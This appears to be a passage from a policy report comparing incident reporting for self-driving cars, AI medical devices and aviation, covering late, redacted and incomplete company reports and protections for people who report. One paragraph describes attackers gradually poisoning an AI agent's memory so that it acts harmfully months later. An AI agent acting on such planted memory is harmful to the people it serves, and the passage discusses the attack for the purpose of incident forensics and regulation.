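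Members of the public can also file a defect petition, a formal request for an investigation, which NHTSA must grant or deny. On 23 September 2026 the agency received one alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA (2026) opened a review on 9 October, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supported the allegation with three links to video footage. No crashes or injuries were on record.

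Speeding is an unusually easy failure for a layperson to document. If a video shows the car's speed, the posted limit and an active school zone sign, anyone can check the claim without understanding the software. Three clips can't show whether the problem affects the whole fleet or a few badly mapped streets, but Tesla's logs could, and NHTSA can ask for them if it pursues the matter.

A video also protects the account from later rewriting. The robotaxi petitioner's evidence went to the regulator unchanged, but when a patient complains to a device company, the company writes the description that reaches the FDA.

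### Patients' and clinicians' reports compared

MAUDE is a poor basis for comparing patients' reports about AI devices with clinicians', because well over half of the reports Babic and colleagues collected don't record whether a health professional first raised the problem. Individual reports still show what each group can contribute.

The heart monitor users were wrong about what their device could do, but they explained how they had understood the result and what they did next. Only the patients could reveal that the word "normal" was misleading people, because a cardiologist would have known that a regular heartbeat doesn't rule out a heart attack and might have seen nothing to report.

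An anonymous report, probably written by a health worker, alleged that insulin dosing software brought down patients' blood sugar twice as fast as other hospitals did and that several patients had come to harm, including one who died. A single patient could hardly have made that comparison. But the report gave no details of individual cases, and the manufacturer could not confirm any of them.

Reporters can recognise an AI failure most easily when they can check the output themselves. According to one report, the algorithm in Sonio Detect, which helps analyse ultrasound images of fetuses, "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". Someone who can read an ultrasound can check for this error by comparing the label with the image. The report doesn't mention any harm to a patient, and Sonio's owner, Samsung Medison, said it did not indicate a safety issue.

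People can also blame the AI for a fault that lies elsewhere in the product. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one, and that some of the others were due to how the data was displayed. It told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some incidents, and it declined to explain each one fully to Reuters. If Medtronic is right, the reports provide little evidence about its algorithm. But a doctor who can't see an abnormal rhythm on the screen may miss it, whether the algorithm or the display is at fault.

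### Simple forms and the problem of noise

These cases support using a short public form that asks people only for what they are likely to know: which product they used, what they saw and did, what happened next and whether they have a photograph, video or screenshot. The company could then supply the software version, and investigators could look for the cause.

Such a form should not require anyone to decide whether AI was at fault. If the question were compulsory, some people who don't know the answer would be put off reporting, and others would guess. The "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form produced badly misleading totals even though specialists at technology companies filled it in.

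The usual objection to easier reporting is that it brings in vague, mistaken and duplicate reports, which make the useful ones harder to find. Staff have to read them all, and software may not help much. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes an attempt to sort device reports with automated text analysis, which was not accurate enough to use, though current language models might do better.

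A regulator could probably handle the reading. If a new form brought in 10,000 reports a year and each took 15 minutes to read, that would be 2,500 hours of work, or less than two full-time jobs. Even if only one report in 200 revealed a fault that the regulator didn't know about, that would be 50 faults a year. Following up the promising reports would take more time, but the regulator can choose how many to pursue.

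Vague reports may have some value too. Ren and colleagues found 18 AI devices with problems coded as "insufficient information", and companies had recalled half of them, compared with 4% of the rest. As with usage problems, the plausible range includes no effect, and heavily reported devices collect more codes of every kind. Still, the result is a reason for regulators not to discard a report just because its author couldn't explain what went wrong.

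A more serious problem is that public reports concentrate on failures that people can see. Tesla owners feel their cars brake, and passers-by can film a robotaxi, but patients are unlikely to notice that a risk score is miscalibrated. An easier reporting form would add many reports of visible failures and almost none of hidden ones, making the record larger but more lopsided. Regulators can reasonably use such reports to decide what to investigate, but not to rank products. A clinic whose software misses three extra tumours a year would have to compare old scans with patients' later diagnoses to find them.

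## How commercial and legal interests shape a report

The manufacturer often has the only data that could reveal the failures people can't see, and it has money at stake in what it reports. This conflict of interest is the basis for a common argument that company-filed records understate harm. The premises are that a company gains from having fewer or milder reports about its product, has discretion over their timing, category, wording and publication, and uses that discretion in its own favour.

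The reporting rules clearly leave many decisions to companies, but it is much harder to show that companies use this discretion to mislead. A late report looks the same whether the company wanted to hide an event or its software lost the data. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as an admission, internal documents, or a run of errors that nearly all favour the company.

### What a company gains

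Tesla has told regulators that it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public, according to AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*.

Crash figures also help to sell cars. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about the statistics Tesla uses to promote Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a driver assistance system. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) drew on a Reuters investigation. Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of it, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Tesla also compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for a broader category, crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older.

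Each of these choices makes FSD look safer. The senators were looking for flaws, so they may have passed over choices that count against Tesla. The airbag comparison is still hard to defend, because federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes that Tesla could have used.

Companies can also have reason to file too many reports, because regulators punish them for failing to report and have little reason to punish them for reporting too much. Amazon, for example, sent NCMEC more than a million reports that it later retracted. A device maker that hears of a trivial malfunction has a similar incentive, since filing a report takes little effort and not filing risks a penalty. Companies are probably most tempted to withhold a report when the event is serious and nobody else is likely to report it.

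### Late reports about medical devices

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date each manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. Companies filed 71.0% of the reports within the 30-day limit, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days.

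The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, and many accounts of the study count those reports as late. BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, and TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns* put the late share at nearly one-third. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) includes the paper's more careful wording, that nearly a third were "not demonstrably submitted" by the deadline. About 600,000 reports, or 13.5%, were late according to the companies' own dates.

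If companies delayed reports to hide the worst news, deaths should be late most often. BMJ Group's figures point the other way.

| Type of event | Reports | Late by the company's own dates | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

The companies may still be at fault. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA as well as to the manufacturer, so a company that held back a report of one would run a high risk of discovery. Also, among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices.

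Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Every manufacturer has some reason to delay bad news, so that motive alone can't explain such a concentration. Those three may have had a deliberate policy, a backlog or a faulty computer system. Volume may also be part of the explanation, because infusion pumps had many late reports and are among the devices manufacturers report on most.

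About two-thirds of the late reports were more than 180 days old. Slow paperwork would usually make a company miss the deadline by days or weeks, so longer delays suggest a different problem. For example, companies may have gone back through old complaints and decided that events they had dismissed were reportable after all. According to HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects*, Everhart and colleagues could not determine the companies' motives, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, did not respond to a request for comment.

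The companies also supply the dates. A dishonest company could hide a delay by entering a later date or leaving the field blank, so some of the companies that look worst may have filled in the form honestly.

### Tesla's late crash reports

NHTSA noticed similar delays in Tesla's crash reports and opened an inquiry on 19 August 2025. *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 123 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes, although most of the crashes had to be reported within one or five days of Tesla learning about them. The 123 reports are equivalent to about 5% of the Level 2 reports Tesla had filed by the end of 2025. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

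A report filed long after a crash may still be on time, because the company may not have received notice of the crash until later. In its letter to Tesla of 10 October 2025, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, NHTSA therefore asked when the company had first received notice of each crash. It also asked for a history of system outages and an explanation of vague sources such as "Internal Data Process Review".

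In the letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company had blamed on a drunk driver. It also asked what Tesla does when a complaint or lawsuit alleges a crash that its telematics don't confirm. The order requires a report even if the allegation is unverified. If Tesla's policy was to report only what its own data confirmed, that was a decision in its own favour, not a technical fault.

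In an earlier version of the letter, dated 25 September, NHTSA wrote that it had information alleging crashes, known from consumer claims, that Tesla might not have reported, and it asked for a list of them. In the October version, the agency asked how Tesla handles such claims but no longer requested the list.

A separate investigation partly supports Tesla's explanation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and that the agency believed these could have led to under-reporting. One of the crashes under investigation killed someone on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla would probably have started sooner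 if its engineers had understood the crash in November, so the timing is consistent with the company having only just recognised what happened, though only its internal records could confirm that.

A company's interests can affect how quickly it notices even an unintentional technical failure. If a fault had stopped Tesla from billing its customers, somebody would probably have noticed within days. A company faces no consequences for missing crash reports until a regulator asks about them, so it has less reason to check that reports are going out.

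In summer 2026, AutoGuide still described Tesla as under investigation for its crash reporting, and NHTSA had announced no finding or penalty. Late reports, whatever their cause, continue to change the figures. According to AutoGuide, a newer release of the data added 139 Tesla crashes to a May total that had looked final. Anyone who charts the latest months may see an improvement that later disappears.

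### Deaths outside the death category

Device companies also choose whether to label an event a death, an injury or a malfunction. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues (2021) reviewed 1,000 reports that they had selected as involving deaths. Filers had not classed 23% of them as deaths, so a search of the death category alone would have missed those reports.

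Some of those labels may have been correct. Babic and colleagues explain that the FDA wants filers to use "death" only when they believe the device caused or may have caused the death. If a patient dies of cancer while attached to a pump with a faulty display, "malfunction" is the right label. But this rule leaves manufacturers, which file most reports, to judge whether their own products may have killed someone.

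Manufacturers also sometimes classify a report as more serious than necessary. Only two of the 943 AI device reports that Babic and colleagues collected were labeled as deaths. Both involved users of Dario's glucose meter, and both described the death as unrelated to the device. Dario did not need to use the most damaging category for its own product, so its choice looks more like carelessness or excessive caution than self-interest.

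Text searches alone can't find the misclassified deaths. Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, counted words in 4,994 reports about a contraceptive implant. Terms in their "death" group appeared 5,558 times, but only ten reports involved a death. Most of the other mentions were statements that nobody had died or that the device had not caused a death.

A fair test of whether manufacturers misclassify deaths deliberately would count errors in both directions. If they wrongly downgraded deaths far more often than they wrongly upgraded lesser events, and did so more often than hospitals, self-interest would be a likely explanation. The 23% figure can't show this because Lalani and colleagues started with reports that involved deaths, which excluded any lesser events wrongly reported as deaths.

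### What Cruise left out

The Cruise case of October 2023 is much stronger evidence of intent, because the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Its written reports on the San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

A report like this can mislead even if every statement in it is accurate. Another vehicle had thrown the woman into the Cruise car's path, so the first impact was largely someone else's fault. Cruise omitted the dragging, the part of the incident for which its automated driving system was most clearly responsible.

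Cruise's staff gave NHTSA the video the day after the crash, so they did not seem to have a consistent plan to hide the dragging. But this makes the written omissions harder to excuse. Cruise filed its second incomplete report after handing over the footage, so it can't have left out the dragging through ignorance.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024, in addition to the $500,000 criminal fine. According to Teslarati, the agency said Cruise had filed a series of incomplete incident reports and made little effort to disclose the dragging. California suspended the company's permit to run driverless cars, and Cruise made major changes to its executive team.

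Cruise's fines were small compared with the roughly $139 million that NHTSA can now seek for a related series of violations. Losing its permit, and with it the driverless rides, probably hurt the company far more. Carmakers that sell Level 2 driver assistance don't need such a permit, so a similar omission would put less of their business at risk.

Cruise's admission proves that a company can deliberately leave out the worst part of an event, but it doesn't show how common this is, because successful omissions go undiscovered. Regulators could catch this one because they had a video to compare with the written report. The FDA has no similar evidence for most device reports in MAUDE.

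### Redacted crash reports

A company can report a crash fully to a regulator and still keep much of the report from the public. Under the Standing General Order, it can claim that three parts of the report are confidential business information: the narrative of what happened, the software version, and whether the car was operating where the system was designed to work. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

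Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially none (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). Electrek (2026) reported in February that Tesla was also redacting all crash descriptions for its robotaxi fleet in Austin, which had been involved in at least 14 incidents since June 2025.

Lambert's news site, Electrek, has been matching the redacted reports to fatal crashes reported in the local press. The public files still contain the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash, and time. Electrek's reporters convert the time to the local time zone, compare it with the time the police gave, and check that the city, vehicle and fatal outcome agree. The method works only if a local journalist covered the crash in enough detail.

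*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two of these matches. On 6 October 2025 a Tesla Model 3 had stopped in the centre lane of a Florida freeway when a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. On 31 October another had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, when a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirmed that driver assistance was engaged and gave the speed as zero, but the public versions don't explain why the cars had stopped. The software might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a defect, or it might have stopped because the driver was no longer responding, which could be a safety feature working as intended.

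Electrek has since found other matches. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model Y turning left killed a Batavia teacher, and that Tesla holds the video. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three.

These matches don't show that driver assistance caused the crashes, and the missing details may sometimes favor Tesla. In Texas, a Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's other driver assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without a narrative, a crash like this could look like a software failure. Because Tesla redacts nearly every report, a redaction isn't evidence that the company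 is hiding something about that particular crash.

The company's fear of financial harm is most convincing for the software version, because competitors could use it to work out which updates improved the system and which made it worse. Researchers want it for the same reason. The case for withholding the narrative is much weaker, since four large competitors publish theirs and it is difficult to call what a car did on a public road in front of witnesses a trade secret. NHTSA could publish the narratives and remove only the technical details that would help a competitor.

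Regulators share the responsibility for this secrecy. In their letter, Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allows the redactions, since it appears to have the power to reject Tesla's claims. Popa reports that the Dutch vehicle regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, also sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request. NHTSA's investigators can still read the full crash reports and find defects, but the redactions stop outsiders from checking whether the agency has missed any.

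### What other reporters stand to gain or lose

The people who might correct a company's account have interests of their own. A hospital that reports a death during surgery creates a written account of something that went wrong in its care, and the family may sue. That risk is a reason to stay silent, although legal protection for good-faith reporting should weaken it. A hospital that does report has a reason to blame the device and protect its staff. But hospitals readily report use problems in MAUDE, so there is little sign that they habitually shift blame.

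Hospitals and other user facilities filed only three of the 4,994 implant reports that Zou and colleagues studied, but this doesn't prove that hospitals fear liability. A doctor can insert the implant in about ten minutes without general anaesthesia, so many of the procedures could have taken place in doctors' offices, which have no duty to report.

Individual clinicians may fear that a report will draw attention to their mistakes. This could help explain why far more health professionals in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* had come across a device-related adverse event than had reported one. Another explanation is that they don't know where to report. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* (2019) surveyed intensive care nurses at a Saudi hospital. More than 66% had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only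 2% could correctly name the national reporting system. Fear of blame can't have been the main obstacle for nurses who didn't know that the system existed, so reassurance alone would have achieved little.

Drivers have an even more direct interest, because a driver who has killed someone may face prosecution, and blaming the automation could help the defence. The victim's family may also prefer to blame the carmaker, because it can pay more. Such allegations may be true, but companies must report even the ones they dispute, so some reports will concern crashes in which driver assistance was not on.

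Competitors could also exploit voluntary reporting, because the FDA publishes reports without names and a company could file complaints about a rival without other companies or researchers knowing. This isn't evidence that competitors do so, and it would be unfair to assume they do while demanding proof of intent for manufacturers.

Campaigners are more open about their aims. They can encourage people who have been harmed to file reports, including many who would otherwise never have heard of a reporting system. These reports may all be true, but they arrive in waves that depend on publicity as well as on when the harm happened.

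### Lawsuits and the Essure record

The implant in Zou and colleagues' study was Essure, a permanent contraceptive made by Bayer that consists of metal coils a doctor places in the fallopian tubes. It contains no AI, but its record clearly shows how lawsuits and publicity can affect reporting. Tens of thousands of women have reported problems such as pain, bleeding and perforation. In 2016 the FDA ordered Bayer to add a prominent warning and run a new safety study. Bayer stopped US sales at the end of 2018, saying demand had fallen sharply.

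Reports about Essure kept arriving as its sales fell. Zou and colleagues studied 4,994 reports from the first ten months of 2018, an average of about 16 a day. Some delay is natural with a permanent implant, because women who received it years earlier could still develop problems. But someone who compared the reports with that year's sales would have thought Essure was becoming far more dangerous.

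Bayer filed 90% of the reports, including all ten that involved a death. Six of those ten originated with lawyers. A lawyer's letter about an injured client counts as a complaint, so a law firm with 1,000 clients could trigger 1,000 manufacturer reports in a short time, many of them about old injuries.

Zou and colleagues don't say what share of the 4,994 reports came from lawyers. Of the reports that listed the occupation of the person who first raised the problem, 90% listed "Other", a category the database doesn't define. Physicians accounted for three reports. In a random sample of 500 reports, only 199 gave the date of the event, so researchers can't tell how much of the total was a backlog. Some women may also appear in more than one report.

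The injuries could be real even though lawyers were involved. In the same sample, 71% of the women had undergone surgery to remove the implant. A lawsuit may give a woman a reason to emphasise her pain, but medical records can confirm an operation. Publicity could still have increased the number of removals by prompting women with mild symptoms to ask for surgery.

Zou and colleagues cite better evidence from a 2015 study, in which women with Essure were about ten times as likely to have another operation within a year as women who had keyhole sterilisation. Because the study compared groups of patients, its result doesn't depend on who complained to Bayer or why.

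Bayer had to file thousands of reports, some of which originated with opposing lawyers. The conflict of interest argument would lead a reader to expect a company-filed record like this one to be too small, since Bayer had every reason to want fewer reports. A researcher who discounted the record as the manufacturer's version of events would have misunderstood where it came from.

Reports about TruDi could increase in the same way now that patients have sued and Reuters has publicised their cases. MAUDE has a field for how the manufacturer learned of an event. If that field had a specific code for lawsuits, researchers could count reports that came from lawsuits separately instead of discarding them.

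## Required and voluntary reporting compared

Bayer's thousands of Essure reports show the main attraction of compulsory reporting, which is that a company's interests should matter less when it has no choice about what to report. A legal duty could remove bias from the safety record altogether only if the company learned of every relevant event and the legal threshold covered the harms that matter. Somebody would also have to notice when a company broke the rules, and the authority would have to be able to read the reports it received.

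Driverless car collisions in California come closest to meeting these conditions. Companies that test such cars there must report each collision within ten days and their total automated mileage every year, with penalties if they don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on the news. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state received at least one collision report every month, while the database had no incident in more than half of the months. The two monthly totals were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

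Abraham and colleagues treat the state's reports as the closest available approximation to the truth, which is reasonable for collisions because a robotaxi operator rarely misses one. The weak correlation doesn't mean that the AI Incident Database is badly run, since a scraped bumper belongs in the state's files but will seldom interest a journalist. Even a complete set of collision reports would omit incidents without a collision, such as a car driving past a stopped school bus.

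### Events the duty misses

For most other products, at least one condition fails before anyone decides whether to report. Ford could not report its two fatal BlueCruise crashes until outsiders told the company about them. A hospital is not legally required to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to explain why it removed a video but not why it recommended one.

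These gaps need different remedies. Better telemetry would have helped Ford learn about its crashes, while a lower reporting threshold could have made Waymo's school bus violations reportable.

AI agents make it harder for companies to know what happened in an incident. An attacker can plant false information in an agent's memory a little at a time, so that the agent does something harmful months later. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that the EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, and that logs kept only that long may be gone before anyone recognises such an attack. A company could then know that something had gone wrong but no longer have the evidence to report how.

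Thresholds are easier to fix, at least in principle. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls them often imperfect but necessary, and says policymakers should be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as adjust its value. This is sensible, but every change makes reports harder to compare over time, as with NHTSA's 2025 rule on tow-away crashes.

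### Whether anybody notices a breach

NHTSA can check carmakers' filings against police reports and local news. The FDA usually can't do this with device makers, so it often has to send inspectors to look through the companies' complaint files.

After inspecting CareFusion 303, a subsidiary of the device maker BD (Becton Dickinson), the FDA (2024) issued a warning letter describing roughly 92,000 complaints about medicines delayed when equipment froze, shut down or malfunctioned, with no evidence that the company had investigated them. The company had told inspectors that it investigated only complaints it considered reportable, but a company often has to investigate a complaint to find out whether it is reportable. The letter doesn't show how many of the 92,000 complaints the company should have reported to the FDA.

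BD was also among the companies with the most late reports in Everhart and colleagues' study. Its spokesperson told MedTech Dive that these reports came from a review of 2 million service records dating from 2018, which the company did after an inspection in March 2020, and were not delayed customer complaints. If so, many of the late reports are a sign that enforcement worked, though only after a long delay.

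In another case, the duty to report did not produce a timely warning. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. According to MedTech Dive, journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

Hospitals and manufacturers are both slow to report on average. *Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* found that manufacturers took an average of 80 days to report deaths, and hospitals and other user facilities took 46, although facilities have only ten working days. A few very late reports can raise an average substantially, so most reports may still have been on time. Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to send more warning letters and suggest that it could publish a list of companies that often report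 late. Publishing a list would cost little, but it should distinguish companies that delayed reporting complaints from those that found old events by searching for them. Otherwise it will discourage companies from searching.

### Reports that the public could not see

A company can follow every reporting rule and still leave the public with a distorted record. In the late 1990s, after scandals over under-reporting, medical device companies faced possible criminal penalties and began sending the FDA thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, told KFF Health News that about 15 people had to review them, and that many were so alike that the work was "mind-numbing" (*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*).

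Kessler's solution became the Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which ran from 1997 to June 2019. A company with an exemption could send the FDA a spreadsheet of well-understood injuries and malfunctions every quarter, half-year or year. Reviewers could scan it for new problems or sudden increases. With few exceptions, companies still had to report deaths individually. The agency granted 108 exemptions, according to MedTech Dive.

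The spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE because, according to FDA, their format was incompatible with the database. They eventually held more than six million records, and hardly anyone outside the agency knew about them. Robert Califf, who had been FDA commissioner until 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were among the exempted devices. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden files. After a stapler locked up during an operation, surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found no similar reports. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

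The exemptions also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, said it had used them for stapler reports until July 2017, while its main competitor, Ethicon, said it had not. A surgeon who compared the two companies in MAUDE would have seen Ethicon's malfunctions but not many of Medtronic's. A consultant to device companies told KFF Health News that a sales representative could print out only a competitor's public reports and use them to persuade a doctor to switch products.

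The gap was even larger for breast implants. Summary reporting concealed more than 350,000 apparent injuries, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*.

The FDA began reforming the programme in 2017 by requiring a companion report in MAUDE with the total number of events, but many detailed records still went only into the spreadsheets. In the first nine months of 2018, the agency accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports that way, according to RAPS. It ended the programme and released the files in June 2019, three months after KFF Health News exposed the programme's scale.

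The FDA defended the programme as a way to review reports more efficiently without sacrificing quality. It did save reviewers from reading thousands of near-identical accounts. But the agency had possessed the stapler reports for years and began reviewing stapler safety only after the investigation appeared. That timing suggests outsiders with access to the data might have prompted action sooner.

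### Why a rise in reports proves so little

In August 2018 the FDA introduced a different kind of summary report through its Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program. Makers of eligible devices can file one quarterly report for each combination of brand, model and type of problem. The report gives the number of malfunctions and appears in MAUDE. Companies must still report deaths and serious injuries one by one. The new programme keeps the main benefit of the old one without hiding the totals.

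*Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* found that the new programme coincided with a rise in manufacturers' reporting, which peaked at 3,135,501 events in 2022. FDA's published files show a similar pattern, with about 1.05 million device records for 2018, 2.95 million for 2022, 2.34 million for 2023 and 2.89 million for 2025.

Reports almost tripled between 2018 and 2022, but this does not mean that devices became almost three times as dangerous. The summary programme also seems an unlikely cause, because combining many malfunctions in one report should reduce the number of records, although companies may have reported more malfunctions once it took less work. The end of the older programme would also have moved reports into MAUDE, but companies had filed only about 481,000 alternative summaries in 2017, a quarter of the later rise. BD's search through its service records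 added more reports, and doctors may have used more devices.

Comparing report counts from before and after a rule change can't show which of these causes raised the total, because any of them could produce the same increase. The FDA warns that the numbers can change because of publicity or a change in a company's reporting process.

Reports can even rise while use falls. *Increasing adverse event reports coincide with declining Medicare billings for interspinous devices* covers small implants that surgeons place between bones of the spine. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, paid for 20,027 of these procedures in 2019 and 10,682 in 2022. Yearly reports in MAUDE rose from 2 to 310 over the same period, so reports per procedure rose about 290-fold. Some of the later reports may concern implants from earlier years, but no plausible decline in safety could explain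 an increase that large.

The same thing happens on a small scale. *Establishment of a medical device adverse event management system for hospitals* describes a hospital that recorded five device reports in 2010, set up a reporting system with an electronic form, and recorded 30 in 2012. Ranking hospitals by their number of reports would have penalized this one for improving its reporting.

Researchers could test whether the 2018 programme caused a rise in reports by comparing device types that qualified for it with similar types that didn't. If reports rose equally in both groups, the programme would be an unlikely cause. Finding out whether patients were coming to more harm would still require evidence from outside the reporting system, such as the rate of repeat operations.

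### How aviation protects people who report

A pilot who misreads an instruction and descends too low may be the only person who knows. If the mistake doesn't cause an accident, a rule that requires accident reports won't apply. The pilot also has a good reason to keep quiet, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives pilots a reason to report unsafe events and situations. Anyone can use it, but most reports come from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and other aviation workers. NASA has run it since 1976 because the FAA recognised that its own power to punish would discourage people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected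 over 2.3 million.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects reporters' identities. Each report has a strip identifying the reporter so that NASA staff can call with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved before sharing the report.

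If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can produce the receipt. The agency may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

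The protection does not cover accidents and crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with names attached.

The waiver of punishment gives pilots who have broken a rule a self-interested reason to report, and AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that pilots often file to qualify for it. A mechanic who notices a confusing manual has no similar incentive. ASRS therefore presumably contains more accounts of broken rules, relative to other hazards, than a complete record would.

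Airlines and other operators run similar programs for their own staff, usually with the FAA and often a union as partners. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programs at 262 operators. Their totals are as ambiguous as those in MAUDE. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a foundation for charter operators, shows that reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that safety may have improved but admits that fewer people may have been taking part.

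EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, both requires reports and protects the people who file them. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other staff must report events that may pose a significant risk, normally within 72 hours. The regulation also provides a voluntary channel for other events. Subject to national criminal law, member states must generally not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn of only through such a report. Employers must not punish staff for what they reported unless it involved wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

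### Who still stays silent

Neither scheme offers much to someone who broke a rule on purpose. A US pilot with a recent violation can still report confidentially but can't get the waiver. The waiver applies only to FAA penalties, so it doesn't protect someone who is afraid of their boss.

That fear had serious consequences in Washington, DC. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Flying magazine reports that commercial aeroplanes and helicopters had over 15,000 near misses there from October 2021 to December 2024, about 13 a day. In 85 cases the aircraft came extremely close.

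The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. At a later hearing, covered by the Washington Examiner, an NTSB investigator said the FAA had mostly reviewed events one at a time for rule violations and had overlooked the pattern. She also said that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad".

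NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA had not acted on warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators. Such a pattern is easier to see after a crash, and thousands of encounters without a collision could have reassured people that the route was safe. Still, a reporting system is meant to pick out the closest encounters, which here numbered 85, or about two a month among hundreds of others.

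The aviation schemes therefore collect reports of near misses and honest mistakes that compulsory crash or injury reports would leave out, but they depend just as much on someone reading the reports together. The table compares them with the compulsory systems for devices, vehicles and platforms.

| System | Who must report | Who may report | Trigger | Protection for reporters | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
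| Devices, US | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals | Anyone | Death, serious injury or, for companies, a dangerous malfunction | FDA removes names; a report is not an admission of fault | MAUDE, with some malfunctions in summaries |
| Vehicles, US | Companies named in NHTSA's order | Anyone, by complaint | Notice of a crash that meets the criteria | No waiver of penalties; companies can claim confidentiality | Public files, with redactions |
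| Aviation, US (ASRS) | Nobody | Anyone | Any safety concern, but accidents and crimes are not protected | NASA removes names; FAA waives penalties for many inadvertent violations | Searchable database without names |
| Aviation, EU | Listed staff and their organisations | Other people in aviation | Event that may pose a significant risk | Limits on prosecution and on punishment by employers | Annual reviews; individual reports stay confidential |
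| Platforms, EU | Platforms | Users and trusted flaggers, to the platform | Decision to restrict content | Platforms leave out personal data | Public database of decisions; only totals for complaints |

### Combined systems for AI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has proposed an AI incident reporting system in which companies would have to report serious incidents, organisations and professionals could choose to report other problems, and members of the public could send in their own accounts.

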